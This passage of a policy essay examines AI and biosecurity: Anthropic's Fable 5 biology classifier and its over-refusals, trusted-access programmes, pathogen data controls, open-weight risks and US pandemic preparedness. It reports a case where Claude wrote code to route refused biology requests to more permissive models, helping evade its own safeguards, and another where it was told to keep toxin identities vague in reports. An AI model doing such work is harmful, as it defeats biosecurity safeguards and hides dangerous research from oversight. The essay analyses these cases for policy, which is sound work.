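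On 30 November Anthropic restricted access further by pausing the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). It separately delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the delay, and that Amodei again called for a law, this time with mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license. The training delay could last longer if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

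A pause on general release still allows a restricted one. If Anthropic gives its next model to selected defenders first, as it did in April, organisations outside that group will have to wait again. They would also be safer from criminals using that model, though not from criminals using a competitor's.

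## Limits on biological use of AI, and models anyone can download

In 2026 Anthropic gave its best hacking model to selected organisations. When it released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June, it at first blocked almost every biology question for nearly all users. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company's tests suggested the model could give someone developing a biological weapon abilities they could not find anywhere else. The alternative to blocking these questions was to hold the whole model back for weeks or months while researchers built a more precise filter.

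### How a hosted model limits biological help

The filter is a classifier. Anthropic's staff write rules about which biology to allow, produce training examples from the rules, and train the classifier on them. When the classifier flags a request to Fable 5, the system passes the request to Opus 5, a model with less biological ability, so the user may get a weaker answer instead of none.

At launch the classifier often flagged requests from people who only wanted to understand their symptoms or laboratory results. In August Anthropic rewrote the rules with expert advice and retrained the classifier, which cut the number of flagged biology requests by about 85% in its tests. Patients, students and doctors benefited most. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, and Anthropic admitted that professional biologists still could not use Fable 5 for research. The 85% figure doesn't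 measure how many dangerous requests now get through, and Anthropic reports only that the new classifier still generally catches them.

A blocked request can also start an investigation. Staff check who holds the account, which institution the work is for, and whether the account is connected to others. They can then ban the accounts and warn other developers or the authorities.

Some researchers can get looser limits. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* reports that in August the company was setting up a programme with the US government to let life scientists use its Mythos models, and had enrolled the first participants. Researchers can now apply to use the latest Mythos model through a Life Sciences Verification Program, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

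OpenAI has a separate model for such users, GPT-Rosalind, which it announced in April in *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). Eligible organisations worldwide have been able to use it since September. OpenAI reviews each application and assigns the organisation to one of two tiers with different safeguards, as its *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* explains.

### One virologist's request

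Suppose a virologist developing a vaccine at a small public health laboratory asks Fable 5 which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) uses this question to show why a classifier cannot judge some requests from their text alone. Both a vaccine designer and someone who wants a virus to escape the immune system would need the answer. Adding that she is a virologist would not distinguish her, because anyone can make the same claim.

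The classifier flags virology, so Opus 5 answers instead, perhaps less well. This is the first place where the system may fail her, because Anthropic deliberately accepts some wrong refusals as a safety margin.

She could then apply for an exemption, but she may not qualify. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is for organisations, which have to describe themselves and their planned work. Another OpenAI scheme is open only to selected institutions with service agreements with the company. A small laboratory might have neither such an agreement nor a biosafety officer to vouch for it. OpenAI concedes in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that the standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers with good purposes. If she works in a country where the developer offers no service, she can't apply at all, and connecting through a server elsewhere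 would make her look like the people Anthropic bans.

Wybitul argues that verification can't make users worse off when a company would otherwise refuse their requests, since they can either accept the refusal or prove who they are. That is true as long as the company does not use verification as a reason to refuse more requests. For questions that models now answer freely, Wybitul accepts that verification would burden users but expects the burden to be small. An identity check costs less than $2, and even if every question about pathogens required one, only about 0.85% of all requests would be affected. But the burden would fall heavily on virologists, because those requests include most of what they ask. Verification also links a real name to every sensitive question, which creates a record that others could steal or demand.

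### Five cases from September 2026

Anthropic's September report on hackers who used its models also covered five biological cases. The company said it knew of no other company that had published evidence of this kind from its own platform.

In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The grant was for gain-of-function research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, at a military research institute. Investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not operate. The platform's developer knew these customers disliked refusals and had built a feature that passed refused requests to a competitor's model.

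Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the network behind them, but the operator was back within days. The developer then changed the platform to send biology requests directly to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the developer had described the job as reducing unnecessary refusals. The research continued, and Claude helped edit its results.

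In another case, a researcher planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block such work, so the researcher used two of the company's weakest models. Anthropic thinks these models gave mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design. The project was at an early stage, but labels in the data suggested that the group had the viruses.

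The classifiers did little in the other three cases. A reseller had more than a dozen customers, and one of them used Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The applicant proposed to weaken a virus by removing a gene, so the classifier allowed it. But knowing which gene protects a virus from the immune system is just as useful to someone who wants to preserve that protection. A fourth user built a catalogue of animal venoms and a system for improving on them, mainly to find painkillers, though the catalogue also covered molecules that paralyse. The fifth redesigned toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports.

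Anthropic had designed its classifier to keep novices from making known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, but these projects involved new compounds that might become medicines. The company concluded that a classifier alone cannot both allow the benefits of such work and prevent the harm.

All five users were working scientists, and Anthropic did not claim that any of them meant harm. Their requests could not have shown whether the work would be used for harm, and perhaps the scientists could not have said either. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive science, and would have honestly given the wrong answer if a company had asked what their work was for.

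### What the cases do to the picture of the lone novice

These scientists were trained, and most did not work alone. At least four had links to state-supported work, and some had access to dangerous viruses. In the expected-attacks model, they belong to the N that existed before AI, the people already able to act. An AI model would mainly make their work faster or more ambitious. The cases support the biosecurity experts who worry more about trained people than about beginners, and they show that safeguards designed for beginners can miss trained people almost entirely.

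These five cases are weak evidence that novices aren't trying. Anthropic chose them from an unknown number of cases, and it had been looking for this kind of user. When it searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Also, a novice who openly asks for help making a weapon is refused, which leaves little to investigate.

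The company also has an interest in the conclusion, because it argues that programmes for trusted users are the only safe way to offer advanced biological abilities, and it runs one. It withheld the names of the institutions and countries to protect the scientists, so outsiders can't check how it interpreted the conversations. Still, it volunteered that a banned operator had returned within days and that Claude had helped the operator avoid Claude's own safeguards. A company that only wanted to advertise would probably have left that out.

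Trusted access would solve less of this problem than Anthropic suggests. Most of the five could probably have proved they were qualified scientists with a plausible project. A reviewer would have had to reject them because of their country or their institution's military links, the kinds of criteria export controls use. Those criteria would not have excluded someone like Bruce Ivins, the US Army scientist whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters.

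### Managed access to specialised biological tools

Biologists also use AI tools that learn from protein structures or genomes instead of ordinary text. Such a tool might predict how a mutation changes a virus, or design a new protein. University groups build many of these tools and often publish the code, the training data and the weights.

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), a report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), proposes matching access to risk. It draws on six case studies, interviews with 15 other experts and a workshop. The framework requires less of users when the developer hosts the tool, because the developer can then watch for unusual use and keep the safeguards in place.

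| Risk level | Example | Who may download the whole model | Who may use a hosted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether two proteins interact | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | General model of proteins or genomes, not tested in a laboratory | Identified, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of one gene-therapy virus that avoid existing immunity | The same, with a reason to use it | Identified, legitimate users |
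| 4, high | Trained on dangerous pathogens and tested against new laboratory data | The same, with a specific project that needs it | The same, with a reason to use it |

An institutional email address may be enough to identify a user at level 2. At level 3, the developer might also hold a video call or check identity documents, and look for publications or other evidence that the person is a scientist. An applicant who wants to download a level 4 model would have to provide documentation of the project, such as a grant, and the developer might contact one of the applicant's colleagues. These checks are lighter than those a careful DNA supplier makes on a suspicious order, since the tool provides only information.

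Some developers already limit who can download their models. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a hosted version of AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, but gives the weights only to academic and other non-commercial users, perhaps partly for commercial reasons.

The framework is weakest at level 4, where it still lets approved users download the most dangerous models. One careless or dishonest user could then publish the weights. Carter and Butchello suggest either licences that forbid sharing or a protected computer system where approved users can work with the weights but not copy them. The protected system is better for the riskiest tools because dishonest people can ignore a licence.

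Researchers have good reasons to resist these restrictions. Open science depends on releasing code, data and weights so that others can check a result or build on it, and many journals and funders require this. Tests of legitimacy also tend to favour people at rich, established institutions over those at newer or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. Some of the experts interviewed said that foreign scientists might distrust a platform run by the US government, and that researchers might not want to identify themselves because their interests could make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation.

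Carter and Butchello reply that a model anyone can download is still useless to people who lack the computers or expertise to run it. More of them could use a hosted version with a simple interface. Journal reviewers could get full access, and a person checking requests for access could accept unusual evidence that an automated check would reject. This answer works well for scientists who only want to use a tool, but less well for those who want to study its inner workings, and it doesn't remove the fear of being identified.

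Someone also has to pay for hosting and checks. Small university groups with high staff turnover might struggle to maintain even a simple registration system, so Carter and Butchello want funders to support shared platforms.

### Five levels of pathogen data

Another approach is to control the data that give a tool its abilities. More than 100 researchers endorsed controls of this kind at a meeting for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar conference. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, turned the idea into five Biosecurity Data Levels, based on what an AI model could learn from each kind of data:

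- Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions.
- Level 1 covers data that reveal general patterns in viruses infecting animals, plants and other complex organisms. Providers would manage access and keep records of it.
- Level 2 covers traits such as which species a virus can infect, for virus families that could cause pandemics in animals. Users would need an accredited identity.
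- Level 3 covers how easily viruses from families likely to infect humans spread, how much harm they do, and how they resist immunity or medicines. Someone would have to approve each use.
- Level 4 covers changes that make potential pandemic viruses worse than the natural versions. Users would go through screening beforehand.

At the top two levels, scientists would run their programs in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system. The data would stay inside, and staff would check the results before releasing them. OpenSAFELY in England already lets researchers study health records this way, though training a large AI model would take far more computing power.

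The rules would apply only to new data, since nobody can withdraw what is already public. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. To limit the burden on science, they propose fixed deadlines for decisions, a right of appeal, and an exemption for pathogens causing a serious outbreak, when researchers need to share data quickly. The rules would bind private laboratories as well as those with government grants, which earlier US policies on dangerous research mostly didn't do.

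The scheme assumes that a model needs detailed laboratory measurements to learn the most dangerous things, but Bloomfield and colleagues admit that this may be wrong. Several models already predict a virus's fitness from genetic sequences alone, and enormous numbers of sequences are public. If models can learn enough from those, the scheme's upper levels would provide much less protection.

### Training a model without dangerous data

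Developers can also leave data out of their own training sets. One version of ESM3, a model that designs proteins, was trained without viral proteins and did noticeably worse on tests involving viruses. Evo 2, a model of genomes, was trained without viruses that infect complex organisms and performed poorly at predicting how mutations affect human viruses.

But some of the researchers behind the data levels later trained Evo 2 further on human viruses, and it got better at predicting those viruses' sequences and which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. So if the weights and the missing data are public, a competent user can undo some of the filtering. The best argument for the data levels is that developers can publish filtered models with less worry if the most sensitive data are hard to get.

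The best-known test of data filtering in language models is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues. They removed text related to biological threats from the training data of fairly small models. The resulting models lacked the dangerous knowledge but were no worse at unrelated tasks. They also resisted relearning it, even after further training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of such text, but they could still use dangerous information that a user supplied in a request. Filtering therefore does more against a novice who doesn't know what to look for than against a scientist who can supply the relevant papers.

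### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

Filtering matters most for open-weight models because anyone who downloads one can remove or avoid most other safeguards. A classifier is a separate program, so someone running the model at home can leave it out. The refusals a model learned in training come with the weights, but further training can remove them cheaply. The developer also can't read users' conversations or ban their accounts. Carter and Butchello expect that once all the parts of a model are public, some version will probably always be available.

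Open-weight models are also close behind the best closed ones. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), calculated from benchmark scores that the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Epoch AI estimated in October that the gap in cybersecurity was six to seven months.

Neither figure is for biology, where the gap could be larger or smaller. Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026. If open-weight models were also three to seven months behind it in biology, one with similar abilities would appear between September 2026 and January 2027. The classifiers on Fable 5 would then have provided less than a year to prepare.

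Closed models probably help open ones catch up. Anthropic reports that seven Chinese laboratories secretly used Claude's answers on a large scale to train their own models. In Anthropic's experiments, a model trained this way did not acquire Claude's safeguards, but it could gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the answers contained little about either subject.

### Marginal risk

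Many supporters of open release accept that it is irreversible but think critics compare it with the wrong baseline. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued that an open model should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning how much it adds to what people can already do with search engines, closed models and other existing technology. They found that research at the time was insufficient to assess this. The NTIA took the same approach in July 2024, concluding that the evidence did not justify restricting weights but that the government should keep monitoring the evidence in case that changed.

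Open weights also have benefits that hosted models lack. A hospital can analyse patient records without sending them to a company, and researchers can study a model's inner workings. Nobody can switch off a model that people have downloaded, whereas users of Fable 5 lost access in June because of a government letter.

Marginal risk is the right thing to measure, but people can misuse it in two ways. One is to let every release raise the baseline for the next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of ten releases increases the number of people able to make a dangerous virus by 20%. Each developer can truthfully say that its own model adds little, but together they multiply the number by

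$$1.2^{10} \approx 6.2.$$

An open model can add risk even when a closed model is equally capable, and overlooking this is the other mistake. If the closed model refuses dangerous requests and its developer bans people who persist, the open model adds whatever those safeguards were preventing. For example, the developer of the chikungunya platform dealt with Claude's refusals by sending requests to models that refused less.

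The evidence has also changed since 2024. Newer models clearly help novices with biology problems at a computer, though not yet in a laboratory. Tests done at release also miss improvements that users make later by training the model further or connecting it to new tools.

The strongest argument for openness is that one developer's restraint achieves little if someone else has already published an equally capable model. This is a reason to test new models against the best open ones, with their refusals removed, and release those that add nothing dangerous, but it doesn't justify publishing a model that is well ahead of them. If a developer thinks hosting a model without a biology classifier is unsafe, it can't consistently publish the weights, since that gives everyone the model without the classifier. It could still publish a smaller or filtered version, as the makers of ESM3 did, or wait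 until defences have improved.

### The law in late 2026

No U.S. federal law requires developers to get permission before publishing model weights. The short-lived export rule of 2025 exempted open weights, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models. California's SB 53 covers both open-weight and hosted models, but it does not forbid open-weight releases. A federal ban on publishing weights would probably revive the dispute over whether published code is speech.

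The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers who publish weights under a free licence are exempt from some of its documentation requirements, unless the model poses a "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of such models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether the models are open or closed. Since August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and to fine one that refuses. A developer can comply by switching off a hosted model, but if the weights are public it can only stop offering downloads, and people who already have a copy can keep using it.

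## Pandemic preparedness as an alternative to restricting access

Since nobody can recall a published model, some dangerous people will probably get help from one. Another strategy is to accept that some attacks and outbreaks will happen, and to limit the damage with early detection, vaccines, protective equipment and a fast response. In the expected-attacks model, this means adding a fourth quantity, D, the harm done by each successful attack:

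$$\text{expected harm per year} = N \times p \times s \times D$$

Halving D does as much good as halving N, the number of people able to attack. Preparedness also reduces the harm from natural epidemics and laboratory accidents. The United States has worked on pandemic preparedness for fifty years, with very uneven results.

### The 1976 swine flu campaign

In February 1976 laboratories identified an unfamiliar influenza virus in soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. It resembled the virus of the 1918 pandemic, and blood tests showed that it had spread to more than 200 recruits. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) describes what the government did next. The account is well informed but hardly neutral, since David Sencer ran the CDC at the time.

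Manufacturers grew influenza vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs and had just finished the year's supply. Officials had to decide quickly because if farmers slaughtered the roosters as usual, production could not restart for several months. On 13 March the CDC proposed making enough vaccine for the whole population, arguing in a memo that the administration could "tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". One member of the government's vaccine committee wanted to stockpile the vaccine without giving it to anyone yet. President Ford chose a full vaccination campaign, and Congress provided $137 million.

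The manufacturers then refused to release the vaccine until the government agreed to cover injury claims, which made many people think something was wrong with it. Clinics still vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks. Doctors began to report cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, among vaccinated people. Discover's *The Public Health Legacy of the 1976 Swine Flu Outbreak* counts more than 450 cases, and History News Network's *Fear of a Swine Flu Epidemic in 1976 Offers Some Lessons* reports that more than 30 of these people died. The cases amount to about one for every 100,000 people vaccinated, and some would have occurred without the vaccine.

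In a pandemic, almost anyone would have accepted that risk. But the expected pandemic never came, and the government stopped the campaign on 16 December. The new health secretary dismissed Sencer in February.

Sencer and Millar still think the government was right to put protection first, though they accept that the decision to begin vaccinating is open to serious debate. Making the vaccine was easy to justify, because waiting would have closed off the option. Giving it to healthy people in October was harder to justify, since by then officials had several more months of evidence and no sign of an epidemic. Officials feared the virus would spread faster than clinics could vaccinate. But the plan set no point at which they had to reconsider, and in 1977 Congress's auditors recommended adding such points to any future decision based on so little data.

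### BioShield and BioWatch

The anthrax letters of 2001 prompted a much larger effort. The US government spent roughly $80 billion on civilian biodefence between 2001 and 2014, though most of the money went to programmes that also served other purposes, such as research on infectious disease.

Project BioShield, created by a 2004 law, set aside $5.6 billion over ten years to buy medicines that had almost no other customers. Its first large contract, $877.5 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine, went to VaxGen, a small company that had never brought a product to market. The government cancelled the contract in 2006 after VaxGen missed a deadline for starting a trial. Over the decade, BioShield still added about a dozen products to the national stockpile, including a safer smallpox vaccine that doctors used against mpox in 2022. Most of the others have seen little use, which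 is the hoped-for outcome for emergency products but makes it hard to tell whether they were worth the money.

BioWatch, which began in 2003, was supposed to detect an attack before people fell ill. Its collectors draw air through filters in more than 30 areas of the country. Technicians take the filters to laboratories, which test them for the DNA of particular agents. Results take 12 to 36 hours.

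GAO's *Biosurveillance* (2015) found that the Department of Homeland Security did not know how well the system worked. Officials said it could detect an attack large enough to cause 10,000 casualties, but they had never specified what the equipment had to do to achieve this. They could not release live anthrax in a city to test it, so they relied on test chambers, harmless substitutes and computer models.

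The system cost $87 million a year and produced 149 false positives between 2003 and 2014 (WRVO, 2015), or about one a month. Officials objected that real DNA from harmless natural relatives of the agents had set off many of these alarms. But after repeated alarms with no attack, a mayor will hesitate to hand out antibiotics in response to the next one.

Attempts to replace BioWatch did no better. GAO reported in 2012 that the department planned an automated system that would give results in under six hours and cost an estimated $5.8 billion over its lifetime. Prototypes were not durable or sensitive enough, according to the Los Angeles Times (2012). The department cancelled the project in 2014 and dropped another upgrade in 2018. GAO's *Biodefense* found in 2021 that the technology for the next attempt was still at an early stage.

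### COVID-19

In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index, produced by NTI, Johns Hopkins and the Economist Intelligence Unit, ranked the United States first of 195 countries for preparedness, with 83.5 points out of 100. About 1.2 million Americans then died of COVID-19, roughly a sixth of the deaths reported worldwide, although the country has about 4% of the world's people. The comparison is somewhat unfair because many poorer countries failed to record most of their deaths, but several rich countries with lower scores did much better than the United States.

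The index gave the United States credit for excellent laboratories but did not account for, among other things, whether regulations would let them test patients. The United States and South Korea both found their first case on 20 January 2020. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a report for Harvard's Belfer Center, points out that the two countries had the same testing technology. South Korea already had emergency rules that let private laboratories use new tests, and it was soon running about 20,000 tests a day. American university and commercial laboratories could make accurate tests too, but they did little good while regulations kept them from using the tests on patients.

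BioWatch played no part in detecting COVID-19 because it was designed to find known agents released into the air, and the virus spread from person to person. Sewage testing was more useful because it detected the virus's genetic material four to seven days before cases surged, and a single sampling site could cover a whole community, including people who never saw a doctor.

Vaccines were the most successful part of the response to Covid-19. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on 10 January 2020, and American regulators authorised the first vaccine on 11 December, whereas new vaccines had usually taken years. Scientists could move this fast because they had already spent decades developing mRNA technology and had studied related coronaviruses. The US government also paid companies to make doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines would work.

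A widely cited model estimates that the COVID-19 vaccines prevented nearly 20 million deaths worldwide in their first year of use. A more cautious 2025 analysis estimates about 2.5 million by the end of 2024. Although the vaccines were developed faster than any before them, they came too late for the first wave, and about 300,000 Americans had died before vaccinations began.

### Alarm and neglect

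US spending on preparedness tends to surge in a crisis and shrink afterwards. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues blame annual budgets, changes of administration, and a Congress that gets more credit for visible emergency spending than for routine work. For example, a disease detector may work well for twenty years without producing a result that politicians can point to.

Supplies that the US government failed to replace are better evidence of neglect than a fall in spending after an emergency, since some of that money was only for the emergency. The government handed out about 85 million protective masks during the 2009 influenza pandemic and had not replaced most of them when COVID-19 arrived. It also let millions of doses of BioShield's smallpox vaccine expire, and had only a few thousand usable doses in the country when mpox broke out in 2022.

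The same thing has happened since COVID-19. The United States built its national sewage monitoring system with emergency money and has never given it permanent funding. In August 2025 the health department cancelled nearly $500 million of mRNA vaccine projects. In January 2026 the country completed its withdrawal from the World Health Organization, which disrupted its access to international data on influenza. A summary of an April 2026 workshop by CGSR (2026), a research centre at the Livermore laboratory, reports that many experts consider the United States more vulnerable to biological threats than ever.

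### How correct warnings lose credit

Officials who warn of a rare disaster will usually look wrong, even if their judgement is excellent. Suppose they act whenever the chance of a pandemic reaches 10%. Nine times out of ten, nothing happens. The chance that five such warnings in a row come to nothing is

$$0.9^5 \approx 59\%.$$

Acting may still have been right every time. If a vaccination campaign costs $137 million, as the one in 1976 did, and would prevent $10 billion of harm in a pandemic (an invented figure), it is worth the money if the chance of a pandemic is above about 1.4%. This calculation leaves out side effects and lost trust, and the lost trust probably did more harm in 1976. Health officials were still cautious about a new swine flu vaccine in 2009 because they remembered that campaign.

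*Possible Is Not Plausible* (Arnold and Mauroni, 2026) argues that far-fetched scenarios have distorted US policy on biological and other unconventional weapons. *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) argues that the US should build several layers of defence before anyone can prove that AI-enabled biological weapons work. The two positions are easier to reconcile if the first measures would be useful even if the warning is wrong. Sewage monitoring and a stock of masks would be, because natural epidemics are certain to come. A rule that makes sense only if AI gives novices dangerous skills needs better evidence that it does.

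### Deciding in advance what would count

In 2023 the White House Situation Room told Raj Panjabi, then the president's senior adviser on biosecurity, that bird flu had infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. The national security adviser asked whether to brief President Biden at once. Panjabi said no, because his team had already agreed to raise an alarm only for sustained spread from person to person. The team compared records from nearby emergency rooms with those of earlier years and found no unusual rise in cases.

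*I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (Panjabi, 2026) proposes doing the same for AI, with three triggers, each tied to an action.

| Trigger | Action |
|---|---|
| Someone without advanced training uses AI to solve laboratory problems that used to need an expert's judgement | Independent evaluators test models before release |
| Someone orders a dangerous AI-designed sequence from a DNA supplier, or runs it through an automated laboratory | Biological design tools carry watermarks and ways to trace their output |
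| Proof that AI has greatly reduced the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work | More screening by DNA suppliers, remote-controlled laboratories and makers of benchtop synthesisers |

Panjabi mainly objects that people announce thresholds without deciding what should follow. Bill Gates said in September that AI had crossed a dangerous biological threshold that year, and nothing happened. On 6 October President Trump and several AI companies signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls. The agreement largely lets each company decide when a risk is serious enough to act on.

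The proposal improves on a general warning, but the AI triggers are less precise than the one for bird flu. Epidemiologists know roughly what sustained transmission looks like and can compare it with a normal year. Nobody has said how much AI would have to reduce the need for hands-on experience to count as a trigger, or who would judge it. A more precise trigger might be a new laboratory trial, large enough to give a clear answer, in which novices with AI complete the central tasks at twice the rate of novices without it.

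Some of the actions also have to come before their triggers. A DNA supplier may not recognise an AI-designed sequence unless the design tool has already marked it, so an agency that waits for the second trigger before requiring watermarks might never notice that the trigger has occurred. New screening rules take years to write, as the history of the American DNA rules shows. Triggers are better suited to steps that an agency can take in days under powers it already has, such as releasing money or pausing a model's release.

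### Resilience or restriction?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI policy should rely mainly on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They made this argument in 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* and developed it in a 2026 essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*.

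One argument against restricting AI models is that it is brittle because it depends on a single control point. Nuclear controls could rely on the scarcity of enriched uranium, but the techniques for building AI are widely known, and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. To keep a dangerous ability away from everyone, a government would eventually have to license releases and ban some open weights, then do the same for the next technology. These rules would burden companies and honest users to prevent harm that someone else might do. If a cheaper training method defeated the restrictions, a country that had neglected its other defences would be poorly protected.

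Advocates of preparedness favour computer security as a precedent. When computer worms began to cause billions of dollars of damage, software makers improved their products, released fixes and paid people who reported flaws. Governments did not restrict access to the internet. Tools that find flaws far faster than a human have been free for years, and defenders have made good use of them.

Software suits this strategy unusually well, because a company can write a fix once and send it to millions of computers almost free. But many computers never get it. In March 2017 the developers of a widely used web program fixed a serious flaw. The credit agency Equifax did not install the fix everywhere, and from May attackers used the flaw to steal the records of about 147 million people. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that schools, hospitals and power grids are under-defended, and they want public money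 to help them. They also think restricting access might be useful in the short run, as when Anthropic gave defenders early access to its Mythos model.

Defence is much slower in biology. Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, argue that AI speeds up attack more than defence, because AI tools may improve at the pace of software while factories, ventilation and stockpiles do not. A virus copies itself, but someone has to manufacture every dose of a vaccine and persuade a person to take it.

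Suppose an outbreak starts with ten people and doubles every five days. International planners hope to develop future vaccines within 100 days of identifying a new threat. By then the outbreak would have doubled 20 times:

$$10 \times 2^{20} \approx 10 \text{ million cases}.$$

If masks, testing and isolation slow the doubling time to ten days, there are only ten doublings and about 10,000 cases. These numbers are invented, and a real outbreak would not grow so steadily, but they show why a vaccine alone is a poor defence against a fast virus. Masks also weaken the claim that defence must always be expensive, because a good mask is cheap, keeps for years and works against a new airborne virus.

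Kaelber, who works on AI-assisted bioengineering and on how viruses move between species, argues in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (2026) that slowing down the leading general models would do less against biological threats than against cyberattacks. He considers specialised programs the most important tools for designing biological molecules. He expects near-term AI threats to resemble those from natural pandemics and existing biotechnology, so he considers the ability to fight pandemics of known viruses the most important defence.

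Resilience and restriction are less opposed than the argument suggests. For biology, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend screening DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials, which also restrict individual access, but at a later stage than restrictions on a model. They are right that later controls also work against people who use an open-weight model or no AI at all. Restricting a model mainly gives defenders time. A few months is long enough to patch a web browser but not to build a national disease-monitoring system, so in biology a delay is worth much more if that work has already begun.

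Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that resilience is politically difficult. It needs money from Congress and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. Given the record since 1976, a government that chose resilience over restriction might well end up with neither.

### The Belfer Center's plan

*Deterrence by Resilience*, which the Belfer Center published in August 2026, combines the two strategies. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want to limit the damage from an attack so reliably that potential attackers doubt it is worth trying. Their main recommendations for the United States, as listed in the Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience* summary, include:

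- **Prevention:** mandatory biological safety tests for advanced AI models, limits on access to the riskiest data, and screening of all DNA orders
- **Detection:** a national monitoring system based largely on sewage, which would read all the genetic material in a sample instead of looking only for known germs
- **Attribution:** tools to tell whether an outbreak is natural, accidental or deliberate, with a reference library of the traces that different laboratories' engineering methods leave behind
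- **Readiness and response:** companies that agree in advance to lend their factories and computers in an emergency, hospitals that are always ready to start a clinical trial, and stocks of protective equipment
- **Resilience:** a new public-private institute for biological AI and data, emergency field teams, and more drug manufacturing at home

To break the cycle of alarm and neglect, they propose a trust fund for early warning that would not depend on annual budgets. It would pay for contracts of five to ten years and release extra money automatically when an outbreak passed a set threshold. The automatic release is Panjabi's idea of a trigger with funding already committed. Private companies would build and run most of the monitoring system to government standards.

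The recommendations do not include cost estimates. The best guide to the cost of detection is the existing sewage monitoring system, on which the federal government spent about $500 million between 2021 and 2024 to cover a little under half the population. Covering the rest would cost more per person because rural sites each serve fewer people. Reading all the genetic material in a sample is also much more expensive than testing for one virus. Even several times $500 million would be small compared with the $13.8 trillion in lost output that the International Monetary Fund attributed to COVID-19, but Congress would have to keep funding the system in years without a pandemic.

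The public also has to tolerate a monitoring system. Sewage from a whole city reveals little about any individual, but samples from a single building or prison could reveal more. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues would require laboratories to remove human DNA and would bar police and immigration officers from using the data unless Congress expressly allowed it. They expect towns to refuse to take part if residents see the system as surveillance.

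The plan's theory of deterrence is more convincing for governments than for individuals. A state that wants a military advantage has less reason to attack a country that can recover quickly. Someone who wants revenge or attention may be satisfied with an attack that kills a few people and closes a post office, and people in Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual" might attack even if they were unlikely to succeed. Better attribution could deter some people who expect to escape. Aum Shinrikyo's leaders, though, still attacked the Tokyo subway after fear of a police raid led them to throw away their purest sarin. Against such people, preparedness works mainly by reducing D, the harm each attack does, which doesn't require the attackers to know about it.
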